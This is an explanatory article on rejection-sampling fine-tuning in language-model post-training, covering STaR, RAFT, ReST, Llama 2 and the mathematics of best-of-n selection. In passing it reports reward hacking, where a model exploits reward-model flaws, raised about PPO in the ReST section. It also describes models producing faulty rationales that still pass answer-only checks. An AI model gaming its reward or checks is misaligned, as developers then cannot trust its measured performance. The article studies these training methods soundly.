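# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the post-training of large language models, from Llama 2 onward

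## What a rejection-sampling round is

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on a selection of its own answers. The model generates several answers to each of many prompts, a scorer selects the good ones, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. One pass through these steps is a round, and developers often run several. The method is part of post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer and, in newer models, to reason at length or use tools. Meta ran rejection-sampling rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, DeepSeek used one in training its reasoning model R1, and papers from autumn 2026 still report them.

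### The models and methods involved

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution. Two answers sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and rejection sampling needs this variation to have something to select from.

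Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. It usually doesn't do the same for the tokens in the prompt, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. SFT makes every answer in the training set more likely, good or bad, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

The scorer in a round is either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives a whole answer a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human or AI judge has preferred, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A verifier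 checks correctness by matching the final answer against a reference or by running unit tests on code. Reward models work on any prompt, including requests for poems, but they only approximate what people want. Verifiers work only on tasks with a checkable result, and they miss errors in anything they don't check, such as the reasoning behind a correct number.

Full RL also samples and scores answers, but it keeps drawing new ones from the current policy and learns from both good and bad answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two usual algorithms. It trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, at each token, how well the answer will score. If an answer scores higher than predicted, it has a positive "advantage" and PPO makes its tokens more likely. If it scores lower, PPO makes them less likely. PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more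 than a set fraction in the desired direction, and a penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. A drawback is the number of models required. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO can involve four large models at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model but otherwise closely resembles PPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the basic version, every token in the answer gets that same advantage.

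Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, so it does not sample during training. It widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. Lambert notes that because only the gap matters, both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

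Training answers are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model and off-policy if they come from an older version or a different model. People who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. A rejection-sampling round starts on-policy but drifts off-policy, because the answers come from a frozen copy of the model while each training step changes the weights.

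### One round in order

The developer first chooses prompts. The simplest source is the set already used for SFT, though Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause some overfitting. The choice also depends on the scorer, because a verifier can only check responses to prompts that have a reference answer or a test.

Next, the model writes *n* answers to each prompt. The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range and says successful runs typically use 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Smaller numbers are also common. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a tutorial for its training software, uses eight in its worked example. The scorer then grades every answer, producing a table with one row per prompt and one column per draw.

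Selection turns that table into a training set. NVIDIA keeps the highest-scoring answer of the eight. With a verifier, the rule can be to keep every correct answer, but rules in practice tend to be stricter. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather-reporting agents that run code, requires full marks from the verifier, at least one call to the tool the question calls for, a validly formatted answer and no infrastructure failure. An answer in which the model repairs its own coding error still qualifies. The project keeps at most two qualifying answers per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. These tie-breaks matter because they teach the model a style that the verifier did not grade.

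The developer uses the selected answers for ordinary SFT. Training usually continues from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that generated them, but it can also start from a fresh copy of an earlier checkpoint. The developer then evaluates the new model on problems outside the training set. A useful control is to train a second model on answers picked at random from the same pool, as Lambert's companion code does with school mathematics problems. If the model trained on reward-selected answers does not outperform the control, either the scores or the sampled answers hold no useful signal. Otherwise, the new model can generate the answers for another round.

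Rounds can be repeated more or less often, and with very frequent repetition the method starts to look like RL. *WHALE* (2026), which trains a model together with the software around it, uses an "online" version. A frozen copy of the latest weights answers a batch of prompts, the model trains on the verified successes, and a fresh copy answers the next batch. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a recommendation paper, the SFT model generates eight answers per prompt only once, and training then runs for two epochs on a fixed set with at most one answer per prompt. Both are rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but the training data in *WHALE* stays much closer to the current policy.

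### A toy case

Suppose a model answers each of three arithmetic questions four times. Each answer is a few lines of working that end in the number shown, and the number in brackets is an invented reward-model score.

| Question (correct result) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Top score keeps | Verifier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 (102) | 102 (0.6) | 102 (0.9) | 96 (0.3) | 102 (0.7) | Answer 2 | Answers 1, 2, 4 |
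| Minutes from 9:40 to 11:15 (95) | 95 (0.5) | 175 (0.8) | 85 (0.2) | 105 (0.4) | Answer 2 | Answer 1 |
| Primes between 100 and 130 (6) | 5 (0.4) | 7 (0.3) | 5 (0.6) | 8 (0.2) | Answer 3 | None |

Keeping the top-scoring answer to each question gives a training set of three examples: 102 for the multiplication, 175 for the journey and 5 for the primes. The last two are wrong. The 175 comes from treating clock times as decimals, and the reward model scored it highest because of how it was written. SFT will train the model to reproduce that mistake just as it trains it to reproduce the correct multiplication.

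The verifier's training set has four correct examples: three differently worded solutions to 17 × 6, the easiest question, and one solution to the journey. It has none for the hardest question, so the model gets no practice where it most needs it. The pass rate, the share of a prompt's answers that the verifier marks correct, is 75%, 25% and 0% on the three questions, and keeping every passing answer produces training examples in the same proportion. A cap on answers per prompt, like the one in *Zephyrus-R1*, reduces the imbalance but can't supply examples for a question with a 0% pass rate.

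The same twelve answers also show how a round differs from full RL. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of one update, in which the change in each token's probability depends on a coefficient. In a rejection-sampling round that keeps every correct answer, the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, with 1 and 0 as the scores, each correct multiplication answer gets about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, while the single correct journey answer gets +1.73 and the three wrong ones −0.58 each. GRPO therefore makes the decimal-clock mistake less likely, whereas the verifier-based round only leaves it out of the training data. GRPO also gives the rare correct journey answer three times the weight of each correct multiplication answer. On the primes question every score is 0, so the scores give GRPO no training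 signal either. Full RL has an advantage there only if a later draw, from an improved policy, gets the question right.

### Four procedures with one name

Writers use "rejection sampling" for at least four procedures, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

Best-of-*n* sampling happens when a model is in use. The system draws *n* answers, scores them and shows the user the best. The weights never change, so the system has to generate *n* answers for every request. Fine-tuning on the best of *n*, the round described above, generates the answers during training and aims to produce a model that writes answers like the best ones at the first attempt.

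In statistics, where the name originated, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that one can't sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a set probability, so a middling candidate is sometimes accepted. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, apply this to language models. Their acceptance probability is exp((*r* − *r*max)/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, *r*max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted, and β is set higher the less one trusts the reward model. With β at 0.5, their default, the four multiplication answers in the toy case would at first have acceptance probabilities of 55%, 100%, 30% and 67%. As β approaches zero, only the top answer is accepted, and Llama 2's developers and others call this limiting case rejection sampling. Liu and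 colleagues object that it relies too heavily on the reward model. They also use the accepted answers differently, building preference pairs from them for DPO-style training.

Some papers also apply the name to training on filtered answers from a different, stronger model, which is the usage most likely to mislead. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), "rejection fine-tuning" means training a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 successful transcripts from a 235-billion-parameter one. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this is distillation, the training of a student on a teacher's output. Its student model resolves 7.0% of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified before training, 28.5% after imitating a mix of the teacher's successful and failed attempts, and 30.9% after imitating only the successes.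 Imitating the teacher therefore accounts for 21.5 points of the gain and filtering for 2.4. A model that samples from itself has no such teacher, so these results are weak evidence of how far it can improve by selection alone.

### Replacing, preparing or packaging RL

Even if a round is a simplified form of RL, developers who can afford full RL still run one, for several possible reasons. The round may replace full RL, because it is cheaper and has fewer ways to fail. It may prepare for RL by producing a policy that already succeeds often enough for the later stage to learn from. It may also come after RL, when the RL-trained model writes answers that become a clean data set for training another model. The main question about the method today is which of these the round does, and how well.

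Recent papers contain all three uses. *Zephyrus-R1* trains models with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone, with RL alone, and with one followed by the other, so it tests the round as both a substitute and preparation. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, uses the round for packaging. After a first stage of RL, the resulting policy writes four answers to each query, and filtering leaves about a million long reasoning examples. These are used to train a fresh model from the pretraining checkpoint. That model then goes through a second stage of RL, so the round also serves as preparation. The stated reason for the round is that RL is an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale. On-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own answers with a teacher's token probabilities as the target, is now an alternative for packaging.

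Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, with no standard implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well. Developers have not released clear settings for the fine-tuning step, and Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course that nobody has published a fully open reproduction of the reward-model version. Much of what outsiders can learn about large-scale rounds therefore comes from developers' own technical reports. These are good evidence of what a developer did, but weaker evidence that the round was needed, unless the developer also trained the same model without it.

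## The research the procedure came from: STaR, RAFT, ReST and related work

The research papers that developed the method between 2021 and 2023 usually include a comparison model trained without the rejection-sampling round, which developers' reports rarely do. Researchers trying to improve reasoning used verifiers because their questions had known answers, while those trying to match human preferences in writing used reward models. Newer models have long surpassed the scores below, which are now useful mainly for comparing training methods.

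### Best-of-*n* as a rival to RL

OpenAI compared best-of-*n* with RL in *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions using a web browser. Both methods started from a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human demonstrations. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from this model, people preferred that answer to a single one 68% of the time. RL against the same reward model slightly improved single answers but added little when combined with best-of-*n*. OpenAI suggested several possible reasons why best-of-*n* did better. It uses more computation on each question and lets the system visit many more websites. The reward model had also been trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-*n*, which may have made it harder for best-of-*n* to exploit. And best-of-*n* doesn't need the careful tuning that RL does.

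In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, Anthropic's RL-trained models seemed about as good as best-of-64 sampling, or better. Anthropic called this comparison very rough because the models came from different stages of the research. Sampling more answers did improve helpfulness as the number rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, using a 52-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size.

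Both papers found best-of-*n* hard to beat, though at the price of up to 64 answers per request.

### Learning from correct reasoning

This line of work on reasoning starts with *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner") by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). *STaR* was inspired by expert iteration, an RL technique from 2017 in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and then helps to build a better expert. In STaR, a check against the known answer takes the place of the expert.

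STaR needs a pretrained model, about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. With the worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J writes a chain of reasoning (a "rationale") and an answer for each question. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the correct answer. For each question the model gets wrong, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again, a step they call rationalization. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, they delete the hint and keep the example as if the model had solved the question unaided. They then fine-tune GPT-J on everything they kept and use the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales. To avoid overfitting, they start each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

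Rationalization produces training examples from questions the model never answered correctly, like the one about primes in the toy case. It helped more on some tasks than others. When adding numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of all sums right. A copy of GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

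On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-J fine-tuned to give the answer directly reached 60.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers. Rationalization had added only 0.5% of the training questions.

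The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. A guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, so some bad rationales pass the filter. Some merely asserted that the chosen answer had whatever property the question asked about. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 consistently produced worse models, because wrong reasoning led to the right answer more often. Later researchers got good results sampling at 0.7 and above, though they started from stronger models.

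Zelikman and colleagues also showed how the loop relates to RL. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient that raises the expected reward is then

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

where x is the question, y the correct answer, and r and ŷ the model's rationale and answer. The sum runs over the questions. The term 1(ŷ = y) is the same coefficient of 1 or 0 as in the toy case, and STaR's filter has the same effect. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it takes the model's most likely answer instead of a random draw and makes several updates on the same batch.

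*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023), a follow-up that first appeared in 2022, does not use an answer key. A 540-billion-parameter model answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Fine-tuning the model on the reasoning that led to those answers raised its GSM8K accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%.

### Ranking answers with a reward model

*RAFT*, short for "reward-ranked fine-tuning" (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, April 2023), turned best-of-*n* sampling into a training loop for human preferences. Each round takes 2,048 prompts, samples 8 to 32 answers to each, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the current model on the kept answers. The best of the *n* answers improves as the model does, so each round has a better target than the last. Only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, so the scale of the reward has no effect.

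The main RAFT experiment started from LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public set of helpful and harmless conversations. RAFT with 32 answers per prompt raised the average reward on held-out prompts from 0.77 to 2.29, and PPO raised it to 2.08. RAFT took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties.

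These figures somewhat overstate RAFT's advantage over PPO. PPO's several models did not fit in memory, so Dong and colleagues trained PPO with low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model. A second PPO run, with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, reached a reward of about 2.16, roughly the same as RAFT with 8 answers per prompt. The judges preferred RAFT with 32 answers per prompt to that PPO run by only 44 to 32, a margin that could be chance on 100 prompts. RAFT does need less memory, however, because it can load one model at a time. A later section covers more recent tests of RAFT against GRPO.

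*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, applied its method to machine translation. Sampling took the most compute, so the method reuses each batch of samples several times. In a "Grow" step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, which join the original human translations, and a reward model scores the whole set. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a rising threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each later step continues from the previous step's model at a lower learning rate, because the data set shrinks as its quality rises.

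In the toy case, a threshold of 0.65 would keep two answers to the multiplication question, the wrong answer of 175 minutes, and no answers to the primes question. RAFT, which ranks the answers to each question, would keep one per question, including a wrong one for the primes. A threshold can keep the best of a bad set out of the training data, but it may also remove prompts that the model handles poorly.

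On German-to-English translation, the supervised starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on all the new samples without a filter gave 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same samples gave 77.8, so most of the gain came from filtering. A second Grow step, followed by three Improve steps, brought the reward to 83.1.

PPO reached only 71.6, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by nearly 8 points. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. Poor tuning seems at least as likely, because reward hacking normally produces a high reward and this run barely raised it. The result is therefore weak evidence against PPO in general.

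The human evaluation results have held up better. Raters scored every version of ReST above the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the ranking by reward model score. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step raised the reward further. The reward model had become less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from those used to train the reward model. Gulcehre and colleagues suggested updating the reward model with new human annotations between Grow steps.

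### How far a model's own solutions can take it

Also in August 2023, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues studied how much a single round of rejection sampling adds to SFT on GSM8K, and how the gain depends on model size (*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*). They fine-tuned each model on the 7,473 human-written training solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per question from it. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept only one of those that used the same equations in the same order. They then trained the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the remaining sampled ones together.

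| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after the round | Correct solutions per question, out of 100 | Distinct correct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained 5 to 6 points, but the largest, LLaMA-33B, gained nothing. It produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones, apparently because it had memorized much of the training set during SFT. The gain seems to depend on the variety of solutions, since keeping all the near-duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them and took much longer to train. The number of distinct solutions grows slowly with sampling. LLaMA-7B produced 1.44 per question from 3 samples,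 2.93 from 25 and 5.25 from 100.

Yuan and colleagues got more varied solutions with less compute by pooling those from the four smaller models. The pool had 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and training on it took LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. Part of that gain is distillation, since LLaMA-7B was learning from stronger models. The 33B model also improved, reaching 57.9% after training on a pool that included its own solutions as well. LLaMA-65B did not improve when trained on the four smaller models' solutions.

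Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about large models in *Beyond Human Data* (December 2023). Their method, ReST-EM, simplifies ReST and is named after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between steps similar to ReST's. It replaces the reward model with a verifier, which makes rising thresholds pointless, and fine-tunes the original base model in every round. They tested it with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming problems. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem and kept at most 10 correct ones for each problem.

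On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so sampling again from the improved model seems to have helped. But the differences are small, and run-to-run variation could explain part of them. In a related test, training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attributed to run-to-run variation.

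On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

They also found that starting each round from the previous round's model, as in ReST, did about as well on APPS as starting from the base model, but clearly worse on HumanEval. Another experiment bears on why training on a model's own answers works. For about 5,000 MATH questions, they trained one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each question and another on a correct model-written solution, and the second copy did better. They attribute this to model-written solutions being closer to what the model would write anyway.

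Singh and colleagues reported slightly larger gains for larger models, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues had found. On MATH the improvement was 5.94% for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.34% for the largest, and on APPS it was 5.6% and 6.4%. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence for a trend, but the gains show that a large model can benefit. Two differences in set-up may explain the disagreement, though neither paper tests them. MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K, so a strong model has more to learn from them. Yuan and colleagues also sampled from models that had already trained on the human solutions to the same questions, while ReST-EM starts from a base model that has only seen examples in its prompt.

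### The five methods side by side

| Method | Scorer | Selection rule | Model trained in each round | Rounds | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Match with the known answer | The model's one answer if correct; otherwise a correct answer written with a hint | Original pretrained model | Until accuracy levels off: 16 on addition, 36 or more on GSM8K | 6B |
| RAFT | Reward model | Highest-scoring of 8 to 32 answers per prompt | Current model | About 10 to 18 | 7B in the main experiment |
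| ReST | Reward model | Everything above a rising threshold | Current model | 1 or 2 Grow steps, with several Improve steps each | Small, as Singh and colleagues classify it |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | Match with the known answer, plus a check of the calculations | One correct solution per distinct list of equations, added to the human solutions | Original pretrained model | 1 | 7B to 33B; 65B with pooled solutions only |
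| ReST-EM | Match with the known answer, or unit tests | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem | Original pretrained model | Up to 3 on MATH; best after 1 on APPS | PaLM 2, small to large (parameter counts undisclosed) |

The three verifier-based methods start each round of fine-tuning from the original model, while the two reward-model methods continue from the current one. Only Singh and colleagues compared the two options directly, and they did so only for code.

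### What Llama 2's developers cited

Meta published *Llama 2* in July 2023, three months after RAFT and a month before Gulcehre and colleagues submitted the ReST paper on August 17. *Llama 2* cites three earlier works in its account of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It cites a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for sampling several outputs and choosing the best by reward, and adds that Deng and colleagues proposed the same re-ranking in 2019, with the reward treated as an energy function. It cites a 2020 paper on text summarization by Scialom and colleagues for fine-tuning on the selected outputs. The reference list includes WebGPT but neither STaR nor RAFT.

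The Bai citation may be a mistake. It refers to *Constitutional AI*, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers, but the best-of-*n* experiments described above are in Anthropic's other 2022 paper, which appears in the reference list under the same first author and year.

The summarization paper has the firmest link to Llama 2, because its first author, Thomas Scialom, was also one of Llama 2's scientific leaders. ReST came out too late to have influenced the published Llama 2 paper and does not cite it, so the two teams probably developed similar loops independently. It is less clear whether STaR and RAFT influenced Llama 2. Meta did not cite them, but someone on the team may still have read them. RAFT may also have appeared too late to affect work already under way. Lambert calls RAFT a "more recent" formalization of what WebGPT, Llama 2 and others had done. RAFT is more recent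 than WebGPT, but it came out before Llama 2.

The two lines of research soon merged. Yuan and colleagues cited STaR, RAFT and Llama 2 together as uses of rejection sampling. A month later, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treated RAFT, ReST and the methods of Llama 2 and of Yuan and colleagues as variants of one procedure, which it called "rejection sampling fine-tuning".

### What later researchers kept

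The basic loop soon became a standard tool. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a training library with a built-in version modeled on RAFT. Researchers have also applied the STaR loop beyond ordinary question answering. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) uses it to train reward models that write out their reasoning before judging an answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar way to teach a model the search behind a solution, whereas STaR teaches only the finished steps.

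Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM because, in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. A model that already has the answer can write a plausible path to it without solving the problem. The usual alternative is to draw more samples for hard questions. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, uses an iterative sampling procedure that prioritizes correct answers to difficult problems. The procedure then keeps answers of medium length, since very short ones may skip steps and very long ones may repeat themselves.

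*ReST-RL* (2025), ReST's successor, moves closer to full RL. It still samples answers and filters them by reward, but it uses the filter to find promising beginnings rather than answers to imitate. The model writes new endings from those beginnings and is trained on the endings with a version of GRPO. On several coding benchmarks, this did better than ordinary GRPO and a version of ReST that used DPO.

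## Choosing how many answers to sample and which to keep

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the selected answers, so the number of answers sampled per prompt and the rule for keeping them determine the training target. Much of their effect follows from simple formulas, which assume that the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of selected answers perfectly. Real fine-tuning falls short of that, so the formulas describe the target of each round rather than its actual result.

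### The best of *n* under a reward model

Suppose we rank every answer a model might give to a prompt by reward, from quantile 0 (worst) to quantile 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of *n* answers falls below quantile *u* only if all *n* do, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ. Its average quantile is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). This is also the probability that the best of *n* beats one fresh answer, because the fresh answer has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the best of all *n* + 1.

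KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution. An answer at quantile *u* is *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as common among best-of-*n* answers as among ordinary samples. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers. Since log *u* averages −1/*n* among them,

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) · E[log *u*] = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The last column of the table assumes that a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution.

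| Answers per prompt | Average quantile of the best | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Sampling more answers brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 1 answer to 4 raises the average reward by 1.03 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 takes 48 extra answers and adds 0.57, while moving the distribution twice as far as going from 1 to 4 does. This movement matters because a model that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep its other abilities, and because drift can make the reward model less reliable, as it did in ReST.

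*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The formula gives 3.17 nats at *n* = 64 and keeps growing. It overstates the divergence whenever the same answer is likely to be sampled more than once, as with "What is the capital of France?". The formula is nearly exact if no single answer has a probability above δ, *n*²δ is far below 1, and the reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. Long answers usually meet the condition on probability.

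The same reasoning shows why developers repeat rounds. If fine-tuning were perfect, a second round with eight answers per prompt would pick the best of eight from a model that already wrote best-of-eight answers. The result would fall below quantile *u* of the original model's rewards with probability (*u*⁸)⁸ = *u*⁶⁴, the same as for the best of 64, but the two rounds would take 16 draws per prompt instead of 64. The KL divergence from the original model would also be the same, so repeated rounds would achieve the same gain in reward with fewer draws, but without reducing drift.

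### Thresholds and probabilistic acceptance

Selection methods include keeping the best answer to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each, in which the best answers score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall leaves out the fifth prompt and includes a second answer to the third, which scores 0.7. Selecting across prompts assumes that their scores are comparable, which reward-model training doesn't ensure because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

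A developer can also sample until an answer clears a threshold. If a share *w* of the model's answers clear it, this takes 1/*w* draws on average, and the accepted answer has an average quantile of 1 − *w*/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/*w*). When *w* is 0.1, the threshold method takes ten draws on average and reaches quantile 0.95 at 2.30 nats, compared with 0.909 at 1.40 nats for the best of ten. It gets more reward from the same average number of draws, but at an equal 1.40 nats it reaches only quantile 0.88. Beirami and colleagues found the same trade-off in their examples.

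A third rule, the random acceptance that Liu and colleagues borrowed from statistics, has an exact link to RL. Full RL often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, α times the KL divergence from the starting policy π. The policy that solves this problem gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to π(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/α). Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate a known lemma: drawing answers from π and accepting each with probability

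exp((*r* − *r*max)/α)

yields exact samples from that optimal policy, if no possible answer has a reward above *r*max. The proof is short. An answer appears among the accepted ones at a rate of π(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/α)·exp(−*r*max/α), and the last factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels.

SFT on the accepted answers thus has the same target as KL-penalized RL, but it can require too many draws. With α at 0.1, an answer whose reward is one point below the ceiling has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Liu and colleagues, who write β for α, replace the unknown ceiling with the highest reward among the candidates drawn so far, which makes the method practical but approximate.

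Anil and colleagues also show that simpler selection rules solve a KL-penalized problem with a reshaped reward. For best-of-*n* selection, the reshaped reward divided by α is (*n* − 1) times the logarithm of the answer's quantile. Best-of-*n* selection therefore implicitly penalizes drift, and raising *n* weakens the penalty.

### Why a verifier's training set fills up with easy prompts

When a verifier checks the answers, the useful quantity is the pass rate *p*, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the expected number of correct answers is *np*.

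Sampling 16 answers to each of two prompts, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05, yields an average of 14.4 correct answers to the easy prompt and 0.8 to the hard one. If all the correct answers are kept, the training set gets an average of 18 easy examples for every hard one. The hard prompt also has a 44% chance of yielding no correct answers, and reducing that chance to below 5% would take 59 samples.

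In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that MetaMathQA, a widely used set of model-written solutions, underrepresents hard problems. In the part based on the MATH competition problems, sampling had produced no correct solution to 51.1% of the hardest training problems. These problems were the largest group in the original training set but accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions.

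Developers can limit the imbalance by capping the number of answers kept per prompt, or remove it by sampling more answers to hard prompts. The figures below are averages for the same two prompts.

| Rule | Draws (easy, hard) | Answers kept (easy, hard) | Easy examples per hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 16, 16 | 14.4, 0.8 | 18 |
| Keep at most four | 16, 16 | 4.0, 0.8 | 5 |
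| Keep at most one | 16, 16 | 1.0, 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Sample until four are correct | 4.4, 80 | 4, 4 | 1 |

A cap requires no extra sampling, but it discards correct solutions to easy problems. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not be overrepresented. With their 32 samples per MATH problem, this cap would reduce the ratio for these two pass rates from 18 to about 6.

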